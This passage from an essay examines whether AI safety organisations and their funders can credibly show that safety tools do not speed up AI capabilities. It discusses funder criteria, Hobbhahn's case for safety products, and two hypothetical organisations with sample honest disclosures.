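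Keeping a scaffold private makes the other claims harder to support, because outsiders can't test it. It also means fewer users to find faults and less to show funders. Coordinal's founder regretted showing the work so late, though the delay came from high personal standards and not the privacy plan. When a friend finally tried the app in February 2026, they couldn't work out the interface. The founder also wished that Coordinal had pursued results like its RE-Bench scores six to ten months earlier, because funders respond to concrete results. But those scores are evidence that the scaffold is good at AI research engineering, and an organisation can't advertise that while claiming that it doesn't accelerate capabilities.

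A reasonable compromise is to let an outside evaluator test the private scaffold and publish the results. The organisation can also release the narrow parts, such as a step that checks summaries against their sources, and keep private the general system for coordinating agents.

### What funders ask for

Funders are well placed to demand this evidence, and some publish criteria on capability side effects. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund launched in December 2023 with a team that had already recommended grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, according to its *Grants* page. The fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it will screen out projects with too high a chance of serious harm, particularly work that may significantly speed up AI progress or could make dangerous AI look safe.

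The ARM Fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. A project can therefore pass despite a serious objection. If three managers give it 5 and a fourth gives it −4 for fear that it will speed up AI, the average is 2.75, which may be enough. The fund doesn't specify how an applicant could show that a project won't speed up AI.

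When a potential donor worried that safety grants were advancing capabilities, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that anyone could be more than 60% or 70% sure that a project would turn out well for the long-term future. The manager also admitted that the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants very well.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set a firmer rule for a $20 million research programme that it ran with two private funders. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving standard performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. One forum user read this as a ban on research that would greatly advance capabilities as a side effect. Another disagreed, because the rule might still allow a tool for understanding models that was more useful for capabilities than for safety. The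 second reading seems right, because the rule restricts only how a project makes systems safer.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning comes closest to the kind of public statement an organisation could make about itself. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, planned to spend $8–10 million on tools such as automated forecasters and fact-checkers. It named two ways the grants might accelerate capabilities, by producing useful training data and by encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks. It still expected the benefits to outweigh the harms, because the sums were modest, the projects focused on particular uses rather than fundamental improvements to models, and the tools should make models more transparent and truthful. It also tried to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

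The statement is good because it names the risks and claims only that the benefits are likely to be larger. But it includes no measurements, and some of the invited projects could well have improved models, such as question sets for training AI forecasters and public evaluations meant to make developers compete on truthfulness. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications in February 2026 and is winding down its forecasting fund.

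Other calls for proposals put less emphasis on capability side effects. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, worth about $40 million, has no test for them in its main text, though the detailed eligibility criteria are in a separate guide. It offers to pay for access to frontier models, so Open Philanthropy evidently didn't regard fees to developers as a reason to refuse a grant. When Coefficient Giving turned down Coordinal's $1 million budget in April 2026, it cited a lack of research experience.

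### When safety has to pay

An organisation can meet all its claims this year and gradually stop meeting them next year, especially if it needs customers. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn considers when a company can avoid this. He had an interest in the answer because he leads Apollo Research, which was turning from a non-profit project into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) when he published the essay.

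Hobbhahn's conditions are that a product must make a profit, speed up safety work more than other work, and make AI agents safer to deploy. What the company learns must also carry over to much more capable systems, and improving the product for customers must improve safety at the frontier. If those last two fail, he thinks building a product is a distraction or worse.

He describes several hypothetical ways a company could get "pulled sideways". A company might sell safety evaluations to laboratories, which then also ask for capability evaluations and reinforcement learning environments. These pay better, so the company makes more of them. Another might build monitors to catch misbehaving agents, find that customers will pay more to learn where their agents lack ability, and move its staff to that work.

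The two products in the first example differ in how much they speed up AI. A company that moves from safety evaluations to capability evaluations may still be doing useful safety work. Open Philanthropy has offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better capability evaluations, as a way to understand and manage the risks. But a company that goes on to sell training environments can't claim that its products leave models unchanged, because a training environment is made to change a model's weights.

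Hobbhahn also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own. A founder can nearly always argue that the profitable choice will help safety later, for example that selling training environments will pay for safety research. Because some of these arguments are right, the wrong ones are hard to spot. One commenter on the essay advised founders to start with whatever product sells, then build something safer a year later, when they have more money and staff. That might work, but until the company makes that change, outsiders can't tell it from one that has given up on safety.

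The case for companies is still fairly strong. Customers find faults that a research group would miss, and investors can supply money faster than donors. Hobbhahn expected that by 2026 or 2027 organisations could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work. He also thinks that firms interested only in profit would build safety products too late, after the harm had begun. Non-profits face pressure too. Coordinal's founder complained that non-profits effectively have one big funder to please, while investors mostly want security software. Hobbhahn thinks governance products are too hard to build, and he would leave most governance work to non-profits.

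Another commenter, who was thinking of building safety monitors, asked whether they would just make AI more reliable and therefore more profitable. The commenter suggested asking whether a purely profit-driven company's capabilities team would build the same thing. The reply, in defence of Apollo's monitors, was that they might make AI products work better but were very unlikely to push the frontier, because laboratories already have hundreds of people working on that full time. The commenter answered that reliable products still make developing models more profitable. Both points can be true, since a monitor can bring in money for the next model without containing any idea that helps to build it.

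A company could publish the share of its revenue that comes from training environments, capability evaluations and general-purpose tools, so that outsiders can see whether it is drifting towards capabilities work. If the share rises from 5% to 40% in two years, they can ask why, even if the company's own staff find its reasons convincing.

### Two invented organisations

Suppose one non-profit runs a literature-review tool for policy staff, and another runs a general research agent for alignment teams. Both rent frontier models, and an outside evaluator has tested both tools.

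| Claim | Literature-review tool | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| It trains no models | True | False, because the agent trains small models in its experiments |
| Its spending is small | $300,000 a year | $1.5 million a year |
| Its scaffold adds little on AI research tasks | Success rate changes by between −4 and +6 points | Success rate rises from 30% to 50% |
| Its users aren't building frontier models | 300 government staff | 60 alignment researchers, 20 of them at frontier laboratories |
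| Others would have built it | The search function, yes; the collection of parliamentary records, probably not | Yes, within about six months |

The literature-review tool's bill comes from 300 people who each run two searches a week, at $10.40 a search, for 48 weeks. By the high estimate, that brings the next model forward by about three minutes a year. The tool's builders can support the first four claims with records and a test, and don't need the fifth. They could accurately say:

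> We train no models and share no data for training. Last year we spent $300,000 on rented models. An outside evaluator found that our tool changed a model's success rate on AI research tasks by somewhere between −4 and +6 percentage points. All our users work for governments, and we know of none who build AI models. We expect our effect on the pace of AI progress to be tiny, but we can't show that it is zero.

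The research agent's builders can't honestly say that they don't accelerate capabilities. Their spending is modest, at 60 researchers running 250 tasks a year for $100 each, but the agent is clearly good at AI research, and a third of its users have colleagues who could use the same methods to build the next model. The builders can argue only that the balance is good:

> Our agent speeds up AI research, including some kinds that could make models more capable. In an outside evaluator's tests, it raised a model's success rate on AI research tasks from 30% to 50%. We give access only to alignment researchers, but a third of them work for companies that build frontier models, and we can't stop those companies from learning from our methods. We think the agent helps alignment enough to justify this risk. Each year we will publish what our users achieved with it, so that others can judge whether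 we are right.

The builders can also argue that a laboratory would have released a similar agent within six months, as long as they tell their donors that, by the same reasoning, donations are paying for only six months of help.
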